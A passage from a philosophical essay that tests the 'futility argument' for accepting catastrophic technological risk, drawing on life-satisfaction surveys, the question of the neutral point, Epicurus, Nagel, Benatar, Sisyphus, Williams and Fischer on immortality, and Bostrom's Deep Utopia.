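Researchers can avoid some of the problems with judging a whole life by asking about shorter periods. Gallup interviewers also ask whether people experienced particular feelings during much of the previous day. Helliwell and colleagues average the answers for three positive items (laughter, enjoyment, and learning or doing something interesting) and three negative ones (worry, sadness, and anger). People report the positive items about twice as often as the negative ones worldwide, and more often in every region, though negative emotions have been growing more frequent everywhere.

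These answers are hard to reconcile with Schopenhauer's pendulum, but they are weaker evidence about the total balance of good and bad, because a "yes" to laughter counts as much as a "yes" to sadness, however mild the amusement or deep the grief. The three negative items also leave out physical pain, which is central to Benatar's case.

Another method is experience sampling, in which researchers ask people at random moments how they feel right then, so that the answers don't rely on memory. In research reported by the LSE, the least enjoyable activities were being ill in bed, caring for adults, and waiting or queuing. The researchers put the cost of an hour of queuing at £12.20, and of an hour of waiting during a commute, such as in traffic, at £17.20. These figures show that people would rather be doing something else, but not whether an hour in a queue is worse than no experience at all.

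The psychologists Matthew Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene came closer to that question. At random times of day, they asked people what they were doing and whether they would skip to the end of it if doing so had no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for example, would skip to the point where the tea was made. William MacAskill, a philosopher who argues for giving great weight to the long-term future, discusses the study, then unpublished, in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022), the study's 8,500 participants chose on average to skip about 40% of their waking time.

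The blog's inference that people find those hours worse than nothing may be hasty. A person who skips the washing-up might just be impatient for the film afterwards, and might answer differently on realising that a lifetime of skipping would leave far less life to experience. Even at face value, the 40% figure doesn't mean that life is bad on balance. If people keep 60% of their hours, the skipped hours outweigh the kept ones only if they are, on average, more than one and a half times as bad as the kept ones are good. That is apparently true for some people. The psychologists also made comparisons designed to show who would skip their entire life, and Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed MacAskill's book, puts the figure at about 12%.

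MacAskill also cites surveys in which people compared the happiness and suffering in their lives. According to Astral Codex Ten, 40% of people in the American survey said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 16% said more suffering, and 44% said about even. Nine per cent wished they had never been born. A survey in India gave similar results.

These answers give pessimists some support, since most Americans didn't say that their happiness outweighed their suffering. But far fewer regretted being born than reported an even balance or worse. Either those people care about things other than happiness, such as their children or their work, or the will to live is distorting their judgement, as Benatar would suspect. MacAskill also discusses surveys that ask people about reliving their lives. Schopenhauer claimed that no sincere and clear-headed person would, at the end of life,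 choose to go through it again. But such a refusal is hard to interpret, since people may love a novel and not want to read it a second time.

### How large would the bias have to be?

Psychological research supports Benatar's claim that people overrate their lives, but the claim covers only the direction of the error. To show that the average life is bad, he would also have to show that the error is large enough to hide a value below the neutral point, where a life is neither good nor bad. How large it must be depends mostly on where that point is set.

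Grilo (2022), in *Global life satisfaction distribution*, estimated how answers to the ladder question were distributed worldwide in 2019 to 2021. He took the averages for 142 countries, assumed that answers within each country followed a bell curve cut off at 0 and 10, and calculated a world average of 5.14. He assumed a neutral point of 0.949. The table applies his distribution to that neutral point and three others. For each, it shows roughly how many people fall below neutral and how much people would have to overrate their lives, on average, for the true average to be below neutral.

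| Neutral point | Basis | People below it | Overrating needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Grilo's assumption | 6% | 4.2 points |
| 2.00 | a British study of 75 people | about 15% | 3.1 points |
| 2.82 | average of the eight estimates | about 22% | 2.3 points |
| 5.00 | middle of the scale | about 47% | 0.1 points |

An error of 2.3 points is slightly more than the present gap between the United States and India. An error of 3.1 points is about the gap between the United States and Lebanon, a country near the bottom of the ranking. Optimism might produce errors that large, but a pessimist would need evidence that it does, and showing that people are generally optimistic isn't enough. But if 5 is the neutral point, almost any optimistic bias would be large enough for the pessimist's argument.

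So Benatar has a better chance of winning by arguing about the neutral point than by arguing about how people rate their lives. The same people supply both figures, and optimism could affect both. Suppose people report an average rating R and a neutral point M, and that they overstate the first by e and the second by f. The true gap between them is then

(R − e) − (M − f) = (R − M) − (e − f).

If people overstate both figures equally, the errors cancel. If they rate their lives too high and also put the neutral point too low, perhaps because they are afraid of death, the errors add up. With R at 5.14 and M at 2, an error of one point in each would still leave the average life 1.14 points above neutral. The average life falls below neutral only if the two errors total more than 3.14 points.

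Optimism is the only one of Benatar's three tendencies that plainly pushes people's ratings of their lives upwards, as he acknowledges. People who compare themselves with luckier neighbours may rate their lives too low. People also adapt to good fortune, so someone who has had clean water and a loving family for forty years may hardly count them. And when people adapt to a misfortune by feeling less distress, their higher rating isn't a mistake, because their lives have become less unpleasant.

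The ratings also vary with how people live. Helliwell and colleagues explain more than three-quarters of the variation in average ratings across countries and years with six factors, including income, healthy life expectancy and having someone to count on. Afghans report terrible lives despite any optimism they may have. These findings count against the idea that people can't tell when their lives are going badly. They don't rule out a bias that raises every country's average by the same two or three points, since that would leave the rankings unchanged.

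Asking people how they felt yesterday leaves less room for rosy memories. People report positive emotions about twice as often as negative ones, so for the two to be equally common, they would have to be forgetting about half of their bad experiences or imagining about half of their good ones. An error that large seems unlikely after only a day. The pessimist's case is harder to dismiss when it rests on how intense bad experiences are rather than how common they are.

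### The people at the bottom

Average scores don't show how badly some people live. In Gallup's data for 2015 to 2017, the lowest tenth of people averaged 1.1 on the ladder and the next tenth 2.8, while the highest tenth averaged 9.2. MacAskill, quoted by Grilo, tentatively guesses that about 10% of people have lives below neutral, which would be more than 800 million people.

Some writers argue that suffering should count for more than happiness. Caviola and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants and found that people consider a population good overall only if it contains more happy than unhappy lives. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies this asymmetry to the ratings in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative world total. Contestabile (2022) connects the idea that suffering predominates with Schopenhauer and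 Buddhism's First Noble Truth, but acknowledges that such surveys suggest the opposite when read in the usual way.

The result depends heavily on the neutral point, as Gallup's ten groups show. If neutral is 5, the groups above it exceed it by a total of 10.0 points, and the groups below it fall short by a total of 7.4. The overall total then turns negative once suffering counts more than about 1.35 times as much as happiness, a weight many people would accept. If neutral is 2, the totals are 33.5 and 0.9, and suffering would have to count about 37 times as much as happiness to turn the overall total negative. Giving suffering extra weight may also count it twice, because a woman who rates her own life at 6 has presumably already given her bad days the weight she thinks they deserve.

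A more serious problem is that the ladder stops at 0, so a person in mild misery and a person in unbearable agony may both give that answer. Gómez-Emilsson (2023) discusses the hypothesis that pain and pleasure vary far more in intensity than ordinary scales suggest, so that the most extreme experiences of either kind are many times stronger than the merely strong ones. The evidence is mixed, with three broad facts listed for the hypothesis and six against it. *How to quantify global human suffering?* describes a pilot survey that tried to measure extreme suffering directly. It asked people how long they had spent at different intensities of suffering from more than 110 diseases, conditions and experiences, on a scale where 10 meant "literally unbearable".

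If suffering at the bottom is intense enough, the world's total could be negative even though most people's lives are good. For the total to be negative with neutral at 2, the lowest tenth would have to average about 33.5 points below neutral, nearly five times as far from it as the luckiest tenth are above it. That is possible, but it wouldn't make life bad for the other nine-tenths. The futility argument is that *ordinary* life is mostly suffering, and a schoolteacher who enjoys her job and her evenings doesn't have a worse life because a stranger is in agony, even if that agony gives her a strong reason to help.

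*Pessimism about the Future* describes a hypothetical asteroid that would destroy all sentient life on Earth. The impact would be bad for some individuals, whose lives would contain less good, and good for others, whose lives would contain less bad. On most of the estimates above, the first group is much larger. But a catastrophe would not be bad for everybody, because some people's remaining years will be dreadful.

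Those years may not have to be dreadful. Average ladder ratings have risen in some countries and fallen in others while people still aged and died as they always have, which suggests that circumstances affect how much people suffer. Schopenhauer thought instead that nature fixes the amount for each person and that circumstances alter only its form. Togo had the lowest average of any country in the 2013 rankings, and its average has since risen by almost 1.4 points. Afghanistan's has fallen by almost 2.7 points in the same period. Most of the countries with the largest falls since 2006–2010 are in or near zones of major conflict. Across the 136 countries with data for both periods, average ratings rose significantly in 79 and fell significantly in 41.

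## Whether death and repetition make a life futile

Supporters of the futility argument complain about death and repetition as well as suffering, and death or repetition could trouble someone who is otherwise doing well. In *A Confession*, a memoir from about 1882, Tolstoy writes that he was not yet fifty and had a loving wife, a large estate and more fame than ever before. He could keep up with the peasants at mowing and do mental work for eight or ten hours straight. But whenever he made a plan, he asked himself what it was for. He wondered what would come of owning 6,000 desyatinas of land (about 16,000 acres) and 300 horses, or why it would matter if he became more famous than Shakespeare. He wanted to know whether his life had any meaning that his death would not destroy. He could find none, and he had to take precautions against killing himself.

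Tolstoy compared himself to a traveller in an Eastern fable. A wild beast chases the man into a dry well, where a dragon waits at the bottom. He clings to a twig while two mice, a black one for night and a white one for day, gnaw at its stem. He sees drops of honey on the leaves and licks them. Tolstoy's honey was his family and his writing, and neither tasted sweet once he had noticed the dragon.

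The man in Tolstoy's well will fall, and he no longer enjoys the honey. Only his loss of enjoyment is a reason to think that he has little to lose by falling, and it doesn't follow from the fact that he will fall. Plenty of people know that they will die and still enjoy life. Tolstoy thought such people were deceiving themselves or were drunk on life, but their enjoyment is real even if they aren't thinking about death at the time.

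Tolstoy had once hoped that progress would give his life a meaning. This belief was shaken when he saw an execution in Paris and when his brother fell ill as a young man, suffered for more than a year and died without understanding why he had lived. Tolstoy wrote that a person who answers the question of how to live by pointing to progress is like a man in a drifting boat who is asked where to steer and replies that he is being carried somewhere. By his own account, he recovered by turning to the life and faith of "the plain working people", who had less than he did and weren't waiting for technology to rescue them. His recovery depended on religion, so it may be of little use to an unbeliever, but it counts against citing his despair as evidence that only radical technology could redeem human life.

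### Epicurus on why death is harmless

More than two thousand years before Tolstoy, Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, had argued that there is nothing to fear at the bottom of the well:

1. Nothing is good or bad for a person who has no awareness.
2. The dead have no awareness.
3. So being dead isn't bad for anyone.

Epicurus argued that death is never present while we exist, because we stop existing when it comes. He thought that people who understood this would stop longing for immortality and enjoy their mortal lives more. He wrote that a wise person prefers the most pleasant time to the longest, just as people choose the more pleasant food over the larger portion.

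If death is never bad for the person who dies, a quick and painless catastrophe would harm nobody, so supporters of the futility argument could defend risking one without showing that human life is miserable or futile. But people who die of old age while waiting for advanced technology wouldn't be harmed by dying either, so preventing their deaths would be no reason to hurry. Ending ageing would still prevent frailty, pain and grief.

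The remaining benefit is a more pleasant life for those who survive. Epicurus would not have valued this much, because he thought the greatest possible pleasure was easy to reach. He wrote that bread and water give it to a hungry person. If someone accepted his view of death but rejected his view of pleasure, they could conclude that the gamble would benefit the survivors and harm no one. But few people will want to accept these views together once they see that they also imply a healthy woman has nothing to fear from risking her life every day for a slightly better lunch.

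### Death as the loss of good years

Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that something can be bad for people even if they never notice it. If a man's friends betray him behind his back, he has suffered a misfortune even if he never finds out. Nagel also imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of an infant. The man is content, and a custodian meets all his needs, but most people would think something terrible had happened to him because they compare his condition with the life he could have had.

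Nagel thinks death is bad for people because it deprives them of the good things that more life would have contained, a view philosophers call the deprivation account. He doesn't think being dead is itself unpleasant. Bach had more life than Schubert, but Shakespeare hasn't suffered more from death than Proust by being dead three centuries longer. Nagel also thinks people don't object to unconsciousness itself, since most of them wouldn't mind being frozen for three hundred years if they then woke up and carried on with their lives.

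The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, pointed out that nobody is upset about the eternity before their birth, and concluded that it is irrational to fear the eternity after their death. Nagel replies that a person who dies could have lived longer, but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. This may not fully explain why people feel differently about the time before birth and the time after death. A woman who began life as a frozen embryo could have been born ten years earlier, but she probably doesn't mourn the missing decade. Dying tomorrow would still deprive her of the years she would otherwise have had.

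The deprivation account creates a problem for anyone who complains about death and also calls present life worthless. Suppose a woman would otherwise live for another *n* years, and each of those years would be worth *v* to her. Dying now then costs her

*n* × *v*.

If *n* is 30 and *v* is 1, she loses 30. If *v* is 0, she loses nothing, and if *v* is negative, she is better off dead. People who say that death is bad because it takes away years of life must believe that *v* is above zero. But step 3 of the futility argument, that the world would lose little if it ended, requires *v* to be close to zero or below it, so the two claims can't both be true of the same years.

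A pessimist could reply that a person's ordinary years are worthless, but death is still bad because it prevents them from reaching the transformed years that technology would bring. This is consistent, but it means that a catastrophe would be bad for the same reason. Suppose a thirty-year-old has a 40% chance of living to see a safe version of the technology, which would give her years worth 1,000 in total. Even if her ordinary years are worth nothing, she would lose an expected 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 in a catastrophe now. An 85-year-old with a 1% chance would lose only 10. On this view, the old and the dying have much more reason to hurry than the young do.

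Knowing that they will die spoils life for some people, and a pessimist might say that it does so for everyone. But the people who rated their lives for Gallup also knew that they would die, and they presumably took any dread they felt into account. Someone who suffers badly from the fear of death has a reason to want relief from it, but reading Epicurus or seeing a therapist could provide that relief without abolishing death.

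Nagel leaves open how much people lose by dying after a normal lifespan. Perhaps missing a thousand years of life isn't a misfortune for a human being, just as blindness isn't one for a mole. He suspects that it may be, because people experience their own future as open-ended, whatever they know about biology. Keats, who died young, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82, but Nagel says it may still be "a terrible thing to die at 82, or even at 806". If technology could extend life that far, the case for developing it would be stronger, but a catastrophe would also be worse, because it would kill people who might have lived those extra centuries.

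### Benatar on death as a second evil

In *The Human Predicament*, the pessimist David Benatar argues that life is bad and that death is bad too, rather than a release. He accepts that death deprives people of whatever good their lives would have contained. He also thinks that people have an interest in continuing to exist, and that annihilation is bad for them even if the years ahead hold nothing good.

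In terms of the earlier sum, Benatar would add a separate cost of annihilation, *a*, so that death costs a person

(*n* × *v*) + *a*.

Suppose *a* is 20 and each remaining year is worth −1. Dying is a net loss of 10 for someone with ten years left (−10 + 20 = 10) but a net gain of 10 for someone with thirty years left (−30 + 20 = −10), although that person is still annihilated. This is why Benatar can regard suicide as reasonable in some cases without calling it a solution to the human predicament.

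It isn't obvious that *a* is above zero. Someone who accepts only the deprivation account could say that annihilation seems horrifying because people imagine losing everything good at once, and that the horror has no basis if there is nothing good to lose. Benatar's view does fit the fact that many people would find little comfort in learning that their remaining years would be neutral.

If Benatar is right, supporters of the futility argument can't reach step 3 just by showing that ordinary years are worth nothing, because a catastrophe would still annihilate about eight billion people. He also suspects that people often call immortality dreadful because they can't have it. But if lives are as bad as he believes, extending them without improving them would add more bad years.

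### Whether a life needs an end

Some people think that death makes life valuable. *Will "The Singularity" rescue us from death?*, an article in the technology magazine Freethink, gives a popular version of this view as an objection to transhumanism: "How can there be life without death?"

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler made a more careful case in a lecture published in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He argues that valuing things involves giving some of them priority over others, and that people have to do this because their time is limited. An immortal person who wanted to be a cellist, a farmer and a judge could do all three in turn and would never have to decide which mattered most. Scheffler also thinks that ideas such as danger, illness and loss get much of their meaning from the possibility of death, and that a human life is partly defined by its stages, from childhood to old age.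 He still thinks it can be reasonable to fear death, even though people could not value a life without it as they value their lives now.

Critics reply that time can be scarce even for people who never die. A girl is six years old for only one year, and a father who missed that year couldn't get it back by living for ever. Immortals could quarrel with a friend and never make up, or spend a thousand years in pain, so they would have plenty of reasons to be careful. Scheffler could answer that most losses would matter less to people who had endless time to recover from them. That seems right for small losses such as a missed concert, but doubtful for the loss of a child.

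In any case, his argument is about people who can never die, and advanced technology is unlikely to produce any. According to the podcast Mortality Matters, the philosopher John Martin Fischer assumes that this kind of immortality is impossible and favours "medical immortality", the indefinite extension of life. Such people could still die, and would still have to choose what to do first. They might feel less pressure to choose well, but people in rich countries live about twice as long as their ancestors did two centuries ago and don't seem to value their children or their work any less.

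Even if Scheffler's view were true of very long lives, it would not support the futility argument. Death would then help make ordinary life worth having, and technology that removed death would do harm.

### Sisyphus

Sisyphus is the usual image of a life spoiled by repetition. In Greek myth, the gods condemned him to roll a rock up a mountain for ever, and each time he reached the top, the rock rolled back down. In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Camus (1942) compares him to a modern workman who does the same tasks every day of his life.

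Camus is most interested in Sisyphus's walk back down, when he has time to think and knows exactly how hopeless his situation is. Camus says this knowledge makes his fate tragic but also lets him rise above it, because "there is no fate that can not be surmounted by scorn". Once Sisyphus stops hoping that a god will give his work a purpose, the rock belongs to him. Camus concludes that we must imagine him happy.

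It isn't clear why we must imagine Sisyphus happy, as Camus concludes. Camus shows that Sisyphus could be defiant, but a man who needs scorn to endure his days doesn't seem happy. His essay does make it plausible that the same routine can be better or worse depending on how a person regards it. He also recounts a version of the myth that bears on the futility argument. In it, Sisyphus got permission to leave the underworld briefly, then refused to go back because he had seen the sun, the warm stones and the sea again. He lived beside the sea for many more years before the gods came to fetch him. He wanted to keep living even though those years presumably contained a lot of repetition.

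In *Good and Evil*, the philosopher Richard Taylor changes the story of Sisyphus to find out what is wrong with his life. He first supposes that the stone is only a pebble, which makes the work easy but just as pointless, so the problem isn't effort or pain. He then supposes that Sisyphus pushes up a different stone each time and that each one rolls down again, which adds variety but no meaning.

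In Taylor's next version, the stones stay at the top and become part of a beautiful temple that lasts. Sisyphus makes the same movements, but they now produce something. Someone might still say that the temple wasn't worth the trouble, but not that his life was entirely meaningless. So repetition alone does not make work pointless.

In another version, the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll stones. The stone still rolls down and no temple gets built, but he now thinks he is in heaven, because he wants only one thing and will have it forever. His life is as pointless as before from the outside, but it has a meaning for him.

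Taylor at first seems to prefer the temple, but then asks what would happen once Sisyphus had finished it. Sisyphus could only look at it for eternity, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". He concludes that wanting to do the work is better than completing it, and he applies this to people. Our achievements crumble and our children take up similar tasks, but the people who built a now-ruined farmhouse cared about the work while they did it and did not need the house to last for ever.

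Many people will find it hard to envy the drugged Sisyphus. On Susan Wolf's account, a meaningful life requires loving things that are worthy of love, and rolling a stone hardly qualifies. Ordinary repetition is usually more worthwhile. A man who cooks dinner every night for 55 years makes about 20,000 dinners. He never finishes the job, but each dinner feeds somebody, so his work achieves something, as Sisyphus's does when his stones become a temple. He may also like cooking, as the drugged Sisyphus likes rolling stones.

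Technology that changed people's desires would do roughly what the gods did in Taylor's story. If this would redeem a repetitive life, people who already like their repetitive work don't need redeeming. If contentment produced this way is worthless, the technology hasn't solved the problem.

### Williams and the woman who was 342

Sisyphus is immortal, and his punishment would be less terrible if he were not. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that anyone's life would become unbearable if it went on long enough. His example is a woman in a play by Karel Čapek. As Fischer (1994) retells the story in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad*, her father gave her an elixir of life when she was 42. At 342, she is still biologically 42, but she has become bored and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

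Williams explains her boredom by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Some desires depend on being alive. Someone may want clean sheets if she will still be alive tomorrow, but she doesn't stay alive for them. Other desires, which he calls categorical, give people a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up. Williams thinks death is usually bad for people because they have categorical desires, but he thinks immortals would eventually run out of them.

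Someone who hopes to avoid the tedium of an endless life by changing over time faces a dilemma. An endless life is worth wanting now only if it is my own and appeals to me as I am. If my character stays the same, I will eventually have done everything that could matter to someone with that character, and life will become tedious. If my character changes, new desires may save me from tedium. But after enough changes, the person enjoying that life will care about nothing I care about, and it is unclear whether I have any reason to look forward to it.

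Williams needs to show that both options are bad, and his case against change is the weaker one. A seven-year-old who wants to be a pirate will probably grow into an adult with very different ambitions, but she still has reason to want to grow up. People often welcome changes in themselves that are gradual and partly under their control. A thousand years of such changes might leave too little of the original person, but each stage of the life would still have good reason to want the next one.

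His case for tedium depends on a prediction about how people would feel after centuries of life. A reader of *The End of Suffering?*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, tries to show that the prediction is certain to come true. The reader argues that if there is always some chance that people will lose interest in what they are doing, they will eventually lose it, and immortals would then have to carry on forever without enjoying it. If the chance were one in a thousand each year, about half of them would have lost interest after 693 years.

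But interest can return. Suppose people who have lost it have a one-in-ten chance of regaining it each year. Over a long enough life they would be interested for

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 99%

of the time. Everyone would still have spells of boredom, as people do now. The reader's conclusion follows only if boredom is permanent once it arrives. Another reader argues that any healthy person with friends and enjoyable challenges would choose one more day over dying tomorrow, and that by induction such people would choose to live for ever. This assumes that the person will still have the friends and enjoy the challenges on each new day, which Williams denies.

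Scheffler has a different objection, according to an article about his views from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He thinks Williams's examples aren't really about immortality and, if they are convincing, apply much more widely. EM had lived for only 342 years, and some people run out of reasons to live at 60. Supporters of the futility argument could cite such people, but only as evidence about those people's own lives. Their cases don't show that most people exhaust their desires in an ordinary lifetime, and a person who dies with an unfinished novel plainly hasn't.

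### Pleasures that do not wear out

Fischer replies to Williams that only some pleasures wear out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may be delighted to reach the top and have no wish to do it again. But people return to good food, music and sex many times without tiring of them. Fischer adds that such pleasures have to be spread out sensibly (Against Professional Philosophy, 2020). Nobody wants to hear the same sonata forty times in a day, but a person may be very glad to hear it once a year. Fischer sees no good reason why properly spaced pleasures could not be repeated endlessly.

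Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, suggest that their opponents picture the things worth doing as books in a large library, which a person with infinite time would finish reading. They point out that some desires are about other people, and the library picture leaves these out. A woman may tire of warm cookies with ice cream and still want her child to enjoy them. The picture also doesn't fit marriage, which most people don't think of as something to finish.

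Some desires may also have no natural end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to understand the universe, and mentions love, friendship and self-improvement as other possible cases. The presenter of a Mortality Matters episode is more sceptical, arguing that people with unlimited time would complete far more projects than Fischer supposes. But the presenter still accepts Fischer's point about pleasure, because repeating something valuable in itself doesn't use up its value, so the thousandth swim in the sea may be as good as the tenth.

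None of this proves that people would enjoy living for thousands of years. Nobody has tried it, and human brains might respond to life quite differently at 790 than at 70. But Williams claimed that every endless life would become intolerable, and Fischer only needs to show that Williams's reasons are too weak to support that claim.

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what people would do with such lives in a world where technology has solved every practical problem. He treats feeling bored and living a boring life as separate problems. People could easily remove the feeling by altering their brains. Human nature would become "entirely malleable", according to *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. The harder question is whether a person who never felt bored might still be leading an objectively dull life.

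According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom starts with pleasures much like Fischer's. He thinks a person might run out of interesting things to find in Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but could keep enjoying a nice cup of tea. A cup on their 200th birthday may be as good as one they drank a century before. He is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate. If they did, he suggests, they could slightly change what they find interesting and learn to notice finer differences. He compares a life that had stopped developing to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but keeps producing new patterns.

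He also points out that novelty runs out early. No lecture will be as new to his students as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. If novelty were what made life good, most people's lives would get much worse before they started school. But adults have other things to enjoy, and they don't usually think their first few years were their best.

Other readers have doubts about Bostrom's answers. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten wonders whether sport would remain exciting if computers could predict exactly how much each athlete would lift, and finds it hard to imagine a story set in such a world. Hammerton's review, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), notes that Bostrom thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning. Bayesian Investor, in another review titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), is friendlier and suggests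 that many critics of utopia fail to imagine it, but was left confused about what interestingness is.

The pleasures that Bostrom relies on most, such as a cup of tea, are already available without superintelligence. If these renewable pleasures can help to justify a life of two hundred years, they can also help to justify one of eighty.

### Curing death without curing repetition

For people who complain about both death and repetition, solving one problem tends to make the other worse. Someone who eats breakfast every day for 80 years has about 29,000 breakfasts. Over 1,400 years, Bostrom's estimate of how long people might live on average if they stopped ageing, the total would rise to about 511,000. It is hard to see why someone who thinks 29,000 breakfasts are too many would want the rest.

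Such a life would not satisfy Tolstoy either, because it would still end. He could ask what will come of his 3,000 years after he dies, just as he asked about his 300 horses. Another reader of Aaronson uses road accidents to show that death would still come. The reader takes them to kill about one person in 10,000 each year. If nothing else killed anybody, half of all people would die within about 7,000 years and 90% within about 23,000.

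Supporters of the futility argument can avoid some of this by hoping that technology will change people's minds as well as their lifespans. It might keep old pleasures fresh, as the gods did for Sisyphus. But the relief from repetition would then come from the change in desire, which could benefit people without extending their lives. Someone who found ordinary life tedious would have reason to support research into mood and motivation, whether or not anyone cured ageing.

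Or it might help people forget. 1000-Word Philosophy mentions that immortals could "recycle" their categorical desires by forgetting that they had already satisfied them. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer imagines people who are tired of utopia spending a century as Napoleon, with little or no memory of who they were before. A little forgetting is harmless and already common. People who reread a detective novel after ten years can be surprised by the murderer again. But a woman who forgot her husband, her children and her work every eighty years would have lost much of what people fear losing when they die. After 1,400 years, her life would look a lot like seventeen or eighteen ordinary lives in a row, and Williams would doubt that the later ones were hers.

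Someone can still consistently complain both that life is tedious and that it ends too soon, if they think a technological transformation would make life wonderful but most people will die before it happens. They aren't objecting to repetition or death in general, since the transformed life would contain both. Their complaint is only that present life is much worse than a life people might have later, which doesn't make present life worthless.

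## The standard by which a life is measured

A life is poor only in comparison with something. A bus driver of 45, for example, might have bad knees, two children he adores and a job that bores him. Someone could compare the rest of his life with being dead, the best life now open to him, or the best life anyone can imagine for him, perhaps a thousand years in a body that never ages.

Suppose that being dead is worth 0 to him and the rest of his life, as it is going, is worth 10. The best life he could have now, with new knees and a better job, is worth 25, and the imagined life is worth 10,000. Then it is true all at once that his life is well worth having compared with death, that it could be a good deal better, and that it looks tiny beside the imagined one.

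Step 3 of the futility argument, that the world would lose little if it ended, depends on the comparison with being dead, because a catastrophe would leave him dead. (Comparing his life with never having existed bears only on whether his parents had reason to have him.) But supporters usually defend the argument by pointing out how much better life could be, which is the comparison with the best life imaginable. The size of that gap reveals almost nothing about what he would lose. Call human life as it goes without the hoped-for technology the baseline, and its value *b*. The gap is then

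10,000 − *b*.

If *b* is 10, the gap is 9,990. If *b* is −10, meaning he would be better off dead, the gap is 10,010. The two gaps differ by about 0.2%, so a person who knew only that the gap was roughly 10,000 could not tell whether his life was worth continuing.

In an essay published by Philosophy Press, Benatar compares ordinary life with the best imaginable one and calls a lifespan of about eighty years "terrible in comparison with a life of youthful vigour" lasting several hundred or thousand years. He adds that the gap between our lives and that standard is wider than the gap between the lives of people who die young and ours. The arithmetic is right, since a woman who dies at 20 gets a quarter of eighty years, while eighty years is only 8% of a thousand. But her parents may wish she had lived sixty more years and still be very glad of the twenty she had.

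*Miserable, Meaningless Lives, and Unwelcome Deaths* asks why death isn't more welcome if human life is as poor and meaningless as Benatar claims. Benatar answers that annihilation is a separate evil. Someone who thinks life is poor only compared with a thousand years of youth doesn't need that answer, because they can want the thousand years and still dread losing the usual eighty. Bostrom keeps the value of present life above zero even when he supposes that life after superintelligence would be 1,000 or 10,000 times better.

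Supporters of the argument give less attention to the comparison with the best life now possible, perhaps because it leads to ordinary remedies. If the driver's life is worth 10 and could be worth 25, he should see a surgeon. Falling short of 25 doesn't make his life meaningless either. Landau argues in *On the Common Claim That One Must Fulfil One's Potential* that people can lead meaningful lives without fulfilling their potential or doing their best, and that fulfilling their potential or doing their best can even make their lives less meaningful.

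### Landau on perfectionism

Landau calls the underlying mistake perfectionism. In his book *Finding Meaning in an Imperfect World*, he rejects the assumption that a meaningful life must include some perfection or some rare and difficult achievement. He thinks a life is meaningful if it has enough aspects that are valuable enough. In *Two Arguments for the Badness and Meaninglessness of Life* (2019), he objects that Benatar ignores most of the scale on which people judge value, which includes "very good", "good" and "good enough" between "superb" and "insufficient". For example, someone who does less for others than Mother Teresa did may still be an exceptionally good person.

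Benatar sets the bar so high because he thinks people censor their own ambitions. In his view, they don't aim to know everything or to live for hundreds of years because they know they can't, and if they did, their lives would no longer seem good to them. Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, replies that people could also imagine living for only a few minutes or knowing as little as a worm, and their actual lives would then look magnificent. Benatar answers that even the cleverest human beings are much closer to knowing nothing than to knowing everything. Landau points out that Warren Buffett is considered rich even though he is much closer to owning nothing than to owning everything on Earth.

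Another of Benatar's thought experiments, about a species called *Homo infortunatus*, is harder to dismiss. Its members live for only thirty years and are almost constantly hungry, though they have some pleasures. When a pessimist says that they might have lived to eighty and eaten three meals a day, the optimists reply that they would then no longer be infortunati. That may be true, but their lives are still wretched. Benatar thinks people are just as foolish when they say that a life free of human hardships would not be a human life.

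Landau agrees that the infortunati have bad lives, because constant hunger is torture and leaves them too weak to do much that is worthwhile. This reason doesn't depend on a comparison with people who are better fed, and starving people could see it as clearly as anyone. To make the same case about the bus driver, a pessimist would have to find something in his life that is bad in the way hunger is, and the thousand-year life would then be irrelevant to the argument.

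Landau's own account of meaning has problems. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2017) gives the example of a person whose sister wins the Nobel Peace Prize. Her prize adds something of great value to that person's life, but doesn't seem to make it more meaningful if they did nothing to help her. The reviewers also doubt that Landau can deny meaning to the life of a harmless, narcissistic playboy, since pleasure is valuable. They may be right about meaning, but the playboy, like Wolf's goldfish keeper, would still lose a great deal by dying.

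Matheson (2024), in *Perfectionism and Vulgarianism About a Meaningful Life*, defends philosophers who reserve the word "meaningful" for outstanding lives, but warns that they must take care to appreciate lives that are good without being meaningful in this sense. A supporter of the futility argument who took this advice could still call the driver's life meaningless, but would have to admit that it was good. Nicholas Waghorn tries to strengthen the view that a life must avoid death to be meaningful, but a thousand-year life would fail that test too.

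### When the better life also falls short

Suppose the driver gets his thousand years, worth 10,000. We can still imagine a life worth 10 million, lived by a mind with pleasures he can't conceive of. That life is worth a thousand times as much as his new one, just as his new one is worth a thousand times as much as his old one. If that ratio made his old life futile, it makes his new life futile too, and a life worth 10 million will look just as bad beside one worth 10 billion.

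This regress undermines the case for accepting catastrophic risk, because the standard that makes present life worthless would make life with advanced technology worthless too. In *Letter from Utopia* (2008), Bostrom writes as a possible future self who urges present-day readers to make that future real. The future self never suggests that improvement will stop, and promises, "As you advance, the horizon will recede."

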